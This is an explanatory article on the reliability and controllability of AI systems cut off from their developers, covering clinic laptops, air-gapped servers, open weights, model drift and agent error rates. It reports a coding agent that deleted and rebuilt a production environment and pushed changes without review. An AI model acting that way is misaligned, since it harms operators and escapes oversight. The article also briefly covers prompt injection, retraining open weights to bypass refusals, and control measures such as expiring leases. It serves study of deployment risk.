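# Reliability and control of AI systems deployed far from their developer

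## What makes an AI system distant from its developer?

Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models do not always run them. A company might run a language model in its own online service while a rural clinic runs an identical copy on a laptop. The company can replace the online copy overnight, read records of how people use it, assign an employee to a difficult case and cut off a user who abuses it. It can do none of this with the clinic's copy if the laptop has no connection to an outside network. Whether AI systems become less reliable or harder to control as such connections weaken is an open question that matters to hospitals, armed forces, robotaxi operators and space agencies.

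Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, describe a diagnostic assistant for clinics, developed at Soroti University in eastern Uganda. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a freely available language model with about three billion parameters, on 27,000 samples of clinical reasoning and compressed the result to 1.93 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop. An installation script downloads the file once and checks that it is intact. After that, the program never opens an outbound connection. Engineers call such a machine air-gapped, meaning that it is kept physically or logically separate from outside networks. The program cannot update the model, return to an earlier version or report how clinicians use it. The team left these functions out deliberately, reasoning that a clinic without a dependable connection cannot rely on a mechanism that needs one.

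Aletheia is a research prototype. Its developers tested diagnosis on ten cases, and the model ranked the correct diagnosis first in eight (95% confidence interval 49% to 94%). The paper is much better evidence of what the arrangement looks like than of how well it works.

### Four flows

The less that passes between a deployed AI system and its developer, the more distant the system is. Physical distance matters only to the extent that it interrupts this exchange. A disconnected server in the developer's basement is more distant in this sense than a connected data centre on another continent. The exchange consists of four flows, any of which can fail while the others continue.

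The developer sends updates to the deployed system, including new weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine what a model computes), security patches, revised safety rules and up-to-date reference documents. The system sends back telemetry, which is data about its inputs, its outputs and its own condition. Without telemetry, a developer may have a fix ready and never learn that anybody needs it.

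The fourth flow is human decisions on single cases. Robotaxi companies use remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere answer a vehicle's requests for advice without driving it continuously. Language-model services do something similar automatically when a small model passes a hard question to a larger one. *HARISSA* (2026), a paper on running language models on laptops and phones, notes that a local-only installation has no larger model to turn to. It can only use more of its own computation, for instance by reasoning longer, taking the majority of several sampled answers, or searching documents already on the device, and none of these brings in outside judgement. The person who decides need not work for the developer, though. In the Ugandan clinic, the health worker in the room decides what to do with each suggestion, so human decisions continue there when the other three flows have stopped.

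Commands to correct or stop a system include withdrawing a faulty version, narrowing what the system may do and shutting it down. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) warns that disconnected installations cannot rely on live detection, policy updates or revocation from the cloud, and have to carry their own checks. It proposes giving each machine a renewable lease on the model weights and its access credentials, which expires when fresh evidence about the machine no longer matches an approved state. This is one form of expiring authorisation, a permission to operate that lapses unless somebody renews it. If the link to the system breaks, an expiring authorisation eventually halts it even though a stop command can no longer reach it.

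The system then follows its fallback behaviour, which is whatever its designers have it do when it loses contact or cannot decide. A diagnostic program can usually decline to answer, but a car that has lost its signal in a tunnel may be in more danger standing still than driving on. Delay also matters much more for some flows than for others. An update that arrives a month late may do no harm, but a stop command can be worthless after a few seconds.

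### The main arrangements

A developer-hosted service has all four flows open. The developer runs the model on machines it controls, every request passes through them, and a new version can reach all users at once. The main limits are privacy rules and the size of the review team, which determine how much anyone at the company reads.

Many customers prefer to reach the same models through a cloud company they already use. Bedrock, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers models from several developers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each model into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer cannot see logs, prompts or answers. These terms can change quickly. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to let AWS send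 their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. According to AWS's *Data retention*, that mode is now legacy, and AWS keeps the traffic for up to 30 days and may review it, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access, but passes none of it to Anthropic.

An air-gapped server is even more distant from its developer. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes racks of equipment on the customer's premises that need no connection to Google. The customer's staff download the software elsewhere, carry it over on a hard drive or thumb drive, and compare a checksum, a short code that changes if the file does. Updates therefore arrive only when the customer wants them, and only as fast as someone can carry them. The customer's own administrators receive the telemetry and issue any stop commands. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* lists generative models for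 both this setting and a connected version, with Gemini models running on hardware in the customer's building. Microsoft also sells connected, intermittently connected and fully disconnected modes. Customers often choose distance for legal or security reasons, even when geography doesn't require it.

Edge deployment means running a model on a device or machine at the place of use instead of in a data centre. People sometimes equate it with disconnection, but an edge device may be online all day. Health applications in East and West Africa cover much of the range:

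- *MAM-AI* (2026) presents an Android application for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar from which no query ever leaves the phone.
- Okenla, John and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-First Quantized AI*, tested a maternal-health assistant that answers offline, with a median delay of about 14 seconds, and synchronises when the connection returns.
- Crane AI Labs, as Google's *Offline MedGemma deployment for health workers in rural uganda* relates, put a version of Google's medical model MedGemma on phones in 15 health facilities, where 268 health workers agreed to take part in a five-day field test.

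An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI released two in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that determined attackers could retrain them to bypass their refusals, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. Businesses that build on these models will in some contexts have to recreate safeguards that OpenAI's own service supplies. A copy in a well-connected data centre may still be about as distant from OpenAI as the laptop in the clinic is from its makers, because OpenAI cannot make anyone install any better version it publishes.

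A spacecraft, or a vehicle with an intermittent link, normally keeps all four flows, but they arrive late. Jim Nottingham, an executive at the computer maker HP, argues in FedScoop's *What outer space teaches federal agencies about secure AI infrastructure* that space systems are usually well connected, but that delay makes real-time response difficult, so computing and decisions often have to happen on board. His article is an opinion piece and HP sells machines for local processing, but engineering can't shorten the minutes a radio signal takes to reach Mars. Delay first harms human decisions on single cases, which can't be postponed the way most updates can.

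The table gives the usual state of each flow. A contract or a configuration can change almost any entry.

| Arrangement | Updates | Telemetry to the developer | Human decisions on single cases | Commands to correct or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-hosted service | At any time | Yes, within privacy rules | Developer's or user's staff | Developer, at once |
| Customer's cloud | Through the cloud company | Little or none; the cloud company may hold records | Customer's staff | Cloud company and customer |
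| Air-gapped server | By portable storage | None, unless the customer hands it over | Customer's staff on site | Customer's administrators only |
| Edge device | When it connects, if ever | When it connects, if its makers provided for it | The person using the device | Remote when it connects; otherwise the user |
| Downloaded open weights | New versions, which users may ignore | None | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |
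| Spacecraft or vehicle with an intermittent link | During contact | Delayed or partial | Often too late for urgent cases | Late; on-board rules fill the gap |

### How a stored model can get worse

A model's weights are numbers stored in a file, and they do not wear out. If the file's checksum still matches, the model is unchanged. Faulty hardware or radiation can corrupt the file, but a fresh copy repairs the damage. Capability decay, a decline in how well a deployed system does its task, must therefore have another cause.

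A system often becomes distant from its developer because the world changes. Drift is change over time in the data a system meets, or in the relation between those data and the right answer. An outbreak of a disease outside the 50 conditions in Aletheia's training would change the data, while a new treatment guideline would change the right answer for patients with the same symptoms. OpenAI's open-weight models have a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. OpenAI trained them to look up later facts with a web browser, but a copy without an internet connection can't do this.

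A local library of documents is the obvious substitute, provided that somebody keeps it up to date, but its benefit may be modest. Okenla and colleagues compared their assistant's answers to 74 questions with and without document retrieval. With retrieval, 11 answers improved, 52 were comparable, four got worse because of what the search returned, and seven were rated lower without clear evidence that retrieval was the cause. The comparison did not directly test ageing.

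A system can also decay because of what it accumulates. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little human input between steps. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that have escaped human control, treats agency as a matter of degree. It describes how agents keep a working memory during a session and then move it into long-term databases. The model's weights stay fixed, but the material it reads before acting keeps growing and includes past mistakes.

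Aletheia is hardly an agent in this sense, but it has a small version of the mechanism. A clinician can save a finished assessment, with or without corrections, and the program offers it again for a matching case. Walusimbi and colleagues have the program label each saved assessment with its date and flag old ones, since medical guidance changes. The label matters because the program repeats corrections word for word, including any mistaken ones.

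Opponents also improve, so a fraud detector may face tricks that criminals devised after its last update. Language models are open to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, and Microsoft advises customers to assume that this will happen. A trading program can also start losing money, even if it performs exactly as it did a year ago, because competitors now have better programs.

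### Reliability and controllability

Reliability is the share of cases in which a system does its task correctly under the conditions it meets. Controllability is whether authorised people can correct, restrict or stop the system in time to matter. Either can fail without the other, though they are easy to confuse because the system people most want to stop is usually one that has gone wrong.

Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which an AWS coding agent, given a routine bug fix, deleted and rebuilt the production environment (the live system on which a service runs), causing a 13-hour outage. Distance did not cause the failure, because the agent was working on its operator's own infrastructure. By their account, the agent also pushed its changes without review. The operator could have required approval, so the main failure was in how the agent did the task, though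 one might also count the missing review as a failure of control.

OpenAI's open-weight models fail in the opposite way. They can answer as well on a stranger's computer as they did when released, but OpenAI cannot restrict or withdraw any copy. An attacker who retrained one might even end up with a highly reliable tool for the wrong purpose. Whoever runs a copy can switch it off, so whether the model is controllable always depends on who counts as authorised.

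Some safeguards work without a link to the developer. Microsoft recommends using a fixed program to check each action the model proposes and permit only those on an approved list. In Aletheia, a similar screen blocks requests for drug doses before the text reaches the model, and it made no errors on 21 test requests. Such rules hold even if the model misbehaves, but nobody can change them remotely, so a rule that is too loose stays in place until someone arrives with a new version.

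### What kind of evidence exists

Few studies vary distance directly. To test its effects properly, researchers would need to install the same model at matched sites, cut one flow at a time, and track the model's accuracy and response to commands for many months. The clinic studies have the right setting, but they are small or brief, and none compares connected with disconnected sites. Bollinger and colleagues report a similar but wider gap in safety work, most of which tests models under laboratory conditions before release, while much less follows them once they are running inside institutions. Part of the difficulty is that the most distant systems send back the least data.

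Distance from the developer also affects staged deployment, in which a developer expands where a system is used, who uses it or how freely it can act step by step, with each step depending on evidence from the last. Aletheia cannot report that evidence itself, so Walusimbi and colleagues plan to have people collect it in a study of at least 500 patient cases across hospitals and health centres. Researchers outside the development team would run the study.

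Most evidence about distance is currently indirect. Research on ageing models and long-running agents studies AI systems themselves, though some of those systems are several generations old. Control engineering, spacecraft and older weapons provide analogies that fit AI systems in some respects better than others. Experience with spacecraft is informative about commands that arrive late, but much less so about a language model whose behaviour can change because of a document it has just read.

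## Does a model get worse if it is left unchanged?

How much an update would help an unchanged model depends on the kind of drift that has occurred. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical systems degrade, distinguishes covariate shift from concept shift. Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs such as symptoms and test results, while P(Y|X), the probability of each answer being right for a given input, stays the same. This happens when a hospital uses a model trained on elderly patients to assess younger ones. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), which a new treatment guideline can cause.

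Suppose a model decides which clinic patients need to go to hospital. It is right for 95% of children and 75% of adults, whose cases are harder. At first, 80% of the patients are children. The table shows this model under three possible changes.

| Situation | Share of children | Right on children | Right on adults | Right overall | Retrained model, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 80% | 95% | 75% | 91% | 91% |
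| More adults come | 40% | 95% | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| More children come | 95% | 95% | 75% | 94% | 94% |
| New guideline changes the answer for one child in ten | 80% | 85% | 75% | 83% | 91% |

Accuracy falls to 83% both when more adults come and when the guideline changes. If adult cases are simply harder, retraining doesn't help in the first situation, so a disconnected clinic loses nothing by going without updates. A real model would probably improve a little on adults after training on more of them. After the guideline changes, retraining would recover all eight points. Drift can also raise a model's measured accuracy, as it does when more children come.

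### How researchers measure ageing

Researchers usually study how a model's performance changes over time by using old, dated records rather than waiting years. They train a model on the records up to a certain date, then test it on records from a month, a year or a decade later. They repeat this with many cutoff dates so that one unusual year does not decide the result.

How much worse an old model appears depends on what it is compared with. Researchers can compare its current accuracy with its accuracy at the time of training, which gives the whole change, including any part that no update could fix. To measure the loss due to missing updates, they can test it on the same new cases as a model freshly trained on recent data. Someone deciding whether to keep relying on a disconnected system needs to know its present accuracy, but the comparison with a fresh model is the relevant one for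 studying the effect of distance from the developer.

### The 91% figure

People who write about ageing models often repeat the claim that 91% of models degrade. The figure comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), whose paper in *Scientific Reports*, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, introduced the phrase "AI aging". They trained four standard kinds of model (a penalised linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted ensemble and a neural network) on each of 32 sets of dated records, for a total of 128 pairs of model and data. The records covered four subjects: the weather in Basel (two sets), waiting times at outpatient clinics (four), flight delays at American airports (15) and closing prices of American stocks (11). None of the models was a language model.

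For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one they trained the model on a year of data ending on a random day and tested it after a random delay. They measured the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between prediction and outcome, and divided the error after the delay by the error at training:

relative error = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

Here t₀ is the day of deployment and dT is the model's age. The study included only pairs in which the model initially explained roughly 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome, and it used records without abrupt breaks. It found degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs, which must be 116 or 117 pairs.

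The paper does not state how far the error had to rise before a pair counted as degraded, so a model whose error rose by a few per cent could count the same as one whose error rose sharply. It also gives no average loss. Elsewhere, Vela and colleagues treat a model as still accurate if its squared error is less than double the original, which allows the typical error to grow by up to about 41%. The pairs also overlap heavily, because 26 of the 32 data sets concern American flights or stocks. Finally, the study compares each model's error with its own error at training, so it cannot distinguish ageing that an update would fix from conditions that had become harder to predict.

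The individual curves are more informative than the total. Some models stayed accurate for years. On the same weather data, the linear regression hardly changed, while the neural network performed well for about a year and then deteriorated sharply. In other cases the median error stayed low but the spread widened, so a user tracking only the median would have missed a growing number of bad predictions. Some errors rose and fell on a 365-day cycle. This cycle was much stronger in a neural network trained on three months of weather than in one trained on a full year, so part of what looks like ageing can be due to seasons missing from the training data.

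Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift may trigger but cannot fully explain. This seems too strong. If the inputs and their relation to the answers stayed the same, a fixed model would on average make the same errors in year five as in year one. So if a model got worse, something in the data must have changed, even if nobody could see the change on a chart. Their curves do show convincingly that the same drift can ruin one model but not another, so monitoring the data alone won't reveal which models need replacing.

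The claim has also become broader as others have cited it. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2022 study as one of two sources for the statement that most clinical AI models become substantially less effective within years, but the 2022 study's only healthcare data were on outpatient waiting times.

### Does the design of the model matter?

Several years later, in *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) tested whether some kinds of neural network age more slowly than others. They divided each data set into periods, trained a new copy of every network on all the data up to each period, and tested every copy on every period. They measured decay as a network's average score on the last period it trained on minus its average score on all later periods. They also plotted "forgetting curves", which show the average accuracy at each gap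 between the training cutoff and the test period.

One task was to tell young men from young women in 37,921 American high-school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. Across 21 networks, the average loss of accuracy ranged from 7.1 to 13.9 percentage points. Two of the larger convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patterns, were right about 92% or 93% of the time on the period they were trained on and lost nearly 14 points on later ones. A small network with no built-in spatial structure lost 7.1 points. Holzinger and Colletti also tested nine encoders that other groups had trained on huge image collections, keeping them frozen except for a simple final layer. These lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points.

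They attribute this to the convolutional networks picking up the visual clues most distinctive of their time, which date fastest as hairstyles, clothes and photography change. They advise buyers to consider how long a model must last between retrainings, as well as its score at release. The advice is sensible, but slow decay can be a poor reason to choose a model. The small network fell only from 69.4% to 62.3%, but the large convolutional network, after falling to 79.0%, still had the best average on later years of any model in the comparison.

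Over very long gaps the forgetting curves converge and cross, and every network ends up close to guessing. This is less alarming than it sounds for systems meant to run unattended for decades, because the far end of the curves partly describes networks that had never learned the task. Only networks trained on the earliest portraits can have a gap of 90 years or more, and those trained on 1905 alone scored between 40% and 70% on portraits from 1905 itself.

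The cutoff date mattered more than the network's design. Convolutional networks trained on portraits up to 1944 lost an average of 16.7 points on later years, while those trained up to 1978 gained 5.3. Of the 21 networks with a 1978 cutoff, 18 did better on later portraits than on those from 1978. Perhaps fashions made the 1978 portraits unusually hard, in which case the gain resembles the one at the invented clinic when more children came. Holzinger and Colletti calculate decay along the rows of their grid, which compares each network with its own earlier score. Measuring how much a network loses by not being updated would require a comparison down a column, such as testing a 1978 network and a 2000 network on the same portraits from 2000.

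The text tasks gave smaller and less regular losses. When the networks predicted star ratings from Amazon reviews written between 2014 and 2023, the error of the worst-ageing network rose by about 18%, while that of the steadiest, built on an encoder called DeBERTa-v3, rose by about 5%. But DeBERTa-v3 was among the fastest to age when the task was to sort the abstracts of scientific preprints into seven subjects. Most of the others lost only about three points on that task over periods of up to 25 years. These results also call for caution because the encoders had been trained on text written long after the early cutoffs, so a model that nominally stopped in 2005 had already been exposed to some later vocabulary.

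### What missing updates cost

Xiong and colleagues directly compared an unchanged model with a fresh one. They predicted which patients with a mental-health diagnosis would attempt suicide within a year, using records from Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Boston. The records run from 2005 into the early 2020s, when American hospitals replaced their system of diagnostic codes and COVID-19 disrupted care. Each model used 103 features from the records, such as counts of past diagnoses and prescriptions, along with age, gender and race.

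They scored the models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who attempts suicide than to a random patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They then set each old model against a "newborn" one, trained in the same year as the test data:

loss = (AUC of newborn − AUC of old model) / (AUC of newborn − 0.5)

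The loss is therefore a share of the newly trained model's advantage over guessing. The paper's own method lost 2.57% after two years and 7.65% after eight. If the newly trained model's AUC is 0.85, a loss of 7.65% leaves the old model at about 0.82. Two of the other methods, one trained on the most recent year alone and one that borrows from similar earlier years, lost more than 17% after eight years, which would leave an AUC of about 0.79. An ordinary regression on all past years pooled lost 12.1%.

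The method, ADAPT, tries to prepare for drift. It fits a separate regression to each past year and treats mixtures of these regressions as possible futures. It discards the mixtures that do badly on recent cases, then picks the model with the best worst-case result across those that remain. This works only if the future resembles some blend of the past, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an event like a new pandemic would need a different method. They also ran the comparison themselves, on fairly simple models.

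Their results again show that the size of a loss is not enough to judge a model by. A very cautious method called maximin lost only 5.16% after eight years, less than ADAPT. But maximin had less performance to lose, since even a newly trained maximin model reached an AUC of just 0.721 in its worst year, against 0.833 for ADAPT.

A model can decline much faster where fashions change quickly. In *From Competition to Collaboration*, Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which new questions on the Stack Exchange forums would attract many views. They trained it on three months of questions from 2024 and tested it every week for a year. Left unchanged, it fell from an AUC of about 0.76 to below 0.45. An AUC under 0.5 is worse than guessing, so some features that had predicted a popular question must have come to predict an unpopular one.

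When Fono and colleagues retrained the classifier every 13 weeks on all the data so far, its AUC mostly stayed between 0.65 and 0.70 and jumped to around 0.80 at each retraining. The lack of updates evidently accounted for most of the decline. This is a side result about one classifier in one year, so its rate of decline can't be assumed to be typical. The hospital models lost a few per cent of their skill in two years, while the forum classifier lost all of it in one, which suggests that the rate depends far more on the subject matter than on the time elapsed.

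### Language models after their training cutoff

All of a language model's training text was written before a date called its training cutoff. Several groups have found that models do worse on test questions published after this date, but *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) found that the result depends on how the questions are written. The lower scores therefore may not show that models get worse with age.

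They collected 20,277 papers in mathematics and physics published between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from some of these papers into 1,643 problems, each with a single definite answer and at least five steps of reasoning. Eight models from four developers, with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025, tried to solve them. If the models got worse with age, they should have scored lower on problems from papers that appeared after their cutoffs. On average they scored 2.19 percentage points higher on those problems (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78).

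Zhang and colleagues then made cloze questions from the same collection of papers by blanking out important terms in the abstracts. This time, scores mostly fell after the cutoff. Three of the eight models lost between 0.7 and 2.3 points when another model judged the answers. Three older models, tested on abstracts from an earlier collection, lost between 3.5 and 5.3 points.

The most likely reason is memory. Having seen an abstract during training gives a model a good chance of restoring its missing words, but helps much less with a newly written problem about the theorem. To check this, Zhang and colleagues used a smaller model, OLMo2-7B-Instruct, whose developers publish its training data. For 40 papers in those data, they estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the cloze questions but only 17.5% of the problems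 written by a language model. The gap is wide, although 40 papers is a small sample.

A fall in scores after the cutoff can therefore mean that the earlier scores were too high rather than that the model has become less able, much as a student looks worse on the first exam whose questions did not leak. Rewording had a similar effect on LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems. Earlier work had found a clear decline there, but it disappeared when o4-mini rewrote the problems so that the same solutions still worked.

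A language model left unchanged can still get worse at some tasks. The mathematics problems contain everything needed to solve them, and theorems stay true. But on multiple-choice questions about dated news events from Wikipedia, all three models tested did 1.0 to 7.6 points worse on events after the cutoff. When the questions were reworded, GPT-4 did better on the later events, but GPT-4o-mini still did 5.0 points worse. Zhang and colleagues can't explain why scores on the mathematics and physics problems rose, but suggest that recent papers may include more trivial results. They had no newly trained model to compare with, so the rise could hide a small loss.

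A model such as the one on the Ugandan clinic's laptop will probably keep its ability to reason through a case, but its facts will go out of date, which Guan and colleagues call knowledge staleness. How much this matters depends on the question, since advice on setting a broken arm will age much more slowly than advice on which malaria drug still works locally.

### A new place can matter as much as a new year

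A model's input can also differ from its training data on the first day, if the model is installed somewhere unlike the places where that data was collected. Statistically, this is the same problem as drift over time. But it exists from the start, so the developer can find it by testing at the site before anyone relies on the model.

The best-known example is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American company that sells hospital record systems, built it to warn staff which patients were developing the condition. The first version was a regression with fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Researchers outside the company tested it in several studies, the best known of which appeared in 2021. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model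 of Sepsis* reports that the AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is good. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of several Epic models, not only the one for sepsis, and found lower and much more variable accuracy than the company had reported.

In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals train on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for this version across 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The apparent improvement is large, but it can't all be credited to local training, because the two versions were tested at different hospitals and with different definitions of sepsis.

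Even the new version's performance varied considerably between institutions, and many of its alarms were false. A model with a good AUC can still produce many false alarms when the condition is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model catches 40 of them but wrongly flags a tenth of the other 950. Staff will receive 135 alarms, of which 95 are false. The researchers recommend that each hospital test the model locally and find ways to silence some alarms.

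Moving a model to a new site can also make its probabilities inaccurate, even if it still ranks patients correctly. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, installed in another where 20% do. The model may still rank the sickest patients highest, but it will tend to underestimate every patient's risk, so a doctor who treats only patients above a fixed level of risk will miss some who need treatment.

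Google tested an AI system for screening diabetic eye disease in Thai clinics, in work published in 2020. Nurses often had to photograph patients' eyes in rooms that they could not darken properly, and the system rejected many of the pictures because their quality was too poor. Slow internet connections added delays. Retraining the system on newer eye photographs would have done little to help, because the clinics needed darker rooms.

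Xiong and colleagues ran one of the few studies to combine age and place, testing models trained in Boston on patients of the Duke University health system in North Carolina. The move did not consistently lower performance. When training and test data came from the same year, ADAPT averaged an AUC of 0.846 at Duke and 0.815 in Boston, though Duke's records cover fewer and later years. When models trained in earlier years were tested on 2020 patients, ADAPT averaged 0.800 at Duke and 0.881 in Boston. That gap of 0.08 is wider than the range of ADAPT's scores on Boston's 2020 patients, which ran from 0.862 to 0.909 with training data up to ten years old.

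Some methods deteriorated more with age when used away from where they were developed. After eight years, the method that draws on similar earlier years had lost 18.0% of its advantage over guessing in Boston and 24.8% at Duke. A developer who has measured ageing only on its own data may therefore underestimate it for a distant customer.

### The case for leaving a model alone

Updating a model to counter decay can break something that worked. A model retrained on new cases may lose what it had learned from old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Guan and colleagues warn that a medical model might in this way become less accurate for a rare disease or a small group of patients, harming future patients who resemble the forgotten cases. An average score could easily hide this loss of accuracy.

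Vela and colleagues warn that models age, but they are also wary of automatic retraining. Retraining can settle on worse parameters, its result can depend on the random numbers used to start it, and it needs a steady supply of recent cases with known answers. They note that many high-risk fields, including healthcare, have preferred to avoid it. A disconnected clinic would find it particularly hard to supply those answers, because someone has to find out what was actually wrong with each patient and send this back.

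Developers can change an online language model at any time, and those changes can affect its users. According to Guan and colleagues, researchers gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions several months apart, and it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Another group found that GPT-4 had become worse at following users' instructions. Guan and colleagues class these cases as performance drift, alongside cases where the model was left unchanged. They are better evidence of the risk from changing a model, since exam questions don't go out of date in a few months and developers do revise hosted models. Some of the different answers may also be due to chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently on the same day.

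Users of a frozen model avoid this kind of surprise. A hospital that has tested one knows which version it tested, and staff can learn where it tends to go wrong. If its output misleads someone, investigators can run the same file again. The hospital can also plan around a known weakness, for instance by sending all cases of a certain kind to a doctor. If the model were updated, the hospital would have to repeat at least part of the testing each time.

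The argument holds only while the cases stay similar to those in the test. Freezing a model fixes its behaviour, but accuracy measured on last year's patients may not hold for this year's. The forum classifier's weights never changed, yet it ended the year performing worse than chance. A frozen model also goes without security fixes, which may matter sooner than any loss of accuracy. And someone has to notice when its accuracy has slipped, which may take more checked cases than a small clinic has.

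Medical studies in Guan and colleagues' review suggest that the choice is often less stark. Models that predicted deaths in hospital from 1.83 million Maryland discharge records remained effective for more than a year after training, then declined gradually. Seven models of acute kidney injury kept their ability to rank patients by risk over nine years, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the real rates. In such a case, a hospital could adjust the probabilities to local rates without changing the rest of the model. The correction is small enough for staff to check by hand, but they would need local outcomes to calculate it.

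Developers can also test for decline before they lose contact. Vela and colleagues recommend using old records to simulate ageing in candidate models, and choosing between them partly by how well they maintain their performance. A developer preparing a model for a clinic that it may not reach again for three years could train each candidate on data more than three years old and test it on everything since. If the candidates' performance barely declines, leaving the chosen one unchanged is a reasonable plan. If it declines as fast as the forum classifier's did, the developer should probably not install a model there without a way to replace it.

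## Does an agent get worse the longer it works alone?

An agent could fail more often the longer it works, because mistakes in its files and notes can carry forward into later work. A diagnostic model handles each case separately, so a mistake about one patient does not affect the next.

A long task can also fail more often than a short one without the agent getting any worse. A typist who makes a mistake on one page in a hundred will probably make one somewhere in a 300-page book, even if page 300 is as accurate as page 1. But an agent might become less accurate as it works, for instance because its memory fills up with outdated notes. The difference matters to anyone who leaves an agent alone for months. Dividing the work into short tasks and checking each one would solve the typist's problem, but an agent with outdated notes would carry them into every new task.

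### How small errors add up

Suppose a task takes H steps, the agent gets each step right with probability r, and nothing ever repairs an error. Then:

probability of success = r^H

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If an outside check repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time.

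| Steps | No repair (r = 0.99) | Nine errors in ten repaired (r = 0.999) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

The check lets the agent take on tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. How often the check has to run depends on how quickly an unrepaired error does harm.

This formula describes the typist. Under it, an agent that has completed 90 of 100 steps correctly has a 90% chance of completing the last ten, the same chance as an agent just starting a ten-step task.

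The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, that one error doesn't make another more likely, that the task needs every step, and that the agent never corrects itself. Real agents often break these assumptions. A coding agent can fix a bug after a failed test, which raises its success rate above the formula's prediction. Errors can also cluster, as when an agent misreads its instructions and gets every step wrong on one task but none on the next. That agent will finish more tasks perfectly than one that makes the same number of errors spread evenly across tasks.

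### Testing the formula

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine language models on four artificial tasks whose answers a program can check exactly. In three of them, the model receives a series of operations and reports the result. It tracks account balances, follows a variable through a series of assignments, or edits a short string. In the fourth, the model must use a tool to follow a hidden chain for a set number of links. Inspecting each point reveals only the next one, so the model can't plan the route in advance. The study analysed 10,664 attempts. The table shows how often each model completed the tool task.

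| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
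| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Seven of the nine models never failed at two steps, and none succeeded more than a third of the time at 16 steps. Every figure is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests each model made only 15 attempts at each length. In that case, a result of 13% could reflect a true rate from about 4% to 38%. Small samples would also explain why Qwen2.5-7B appears to improve between four and 16 steps.

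Across all four tasks, the formula fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But on the tool task, the success rates of some of the stronger models fell much more abruptly than the formula predicts. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time at eight steps, so the formula predicts about 76% at 16 steps (0.87 squared), but the actual rate was 13%.

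Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long attempts to 44% in the last third. This drop may largely be the effect of earlier errors, rather than a sign that the agent was getting worse. Once a model has an account balance wrong, its later balances will usually be wrong too, even if it does the remaining arithmetic correctly. The models rarely recovered after a first error, which typically came about a third of the way through.

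Another experiment, using the three tasks without a tool, tested whether the growing length of the text, rather than the number of steps, caused the decline. When the model received one operation at a time and could see the whole conversation, each doubling of the number of steps cut its odds of success by about 36%. The reduction was about 50% when the model saw only recent turns and a short record carried forward, and about 33% when it received all the operations at once. Shortening the text therefore made the decline steeper. Developers often cut old text to save money and time, but in these tasks doing so would have removed working that the model still needed.

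The study is a preprint by one author, Mittal, an engineer at Microsoft AI who published it as an independent researcher. Most of the models were small or already old when it appeared in September 2026. Mittal concludes that eventual collapse is mathematically certain because r never reaches 1, but this follows only if neither the agent nor anyone else repairs the errors.

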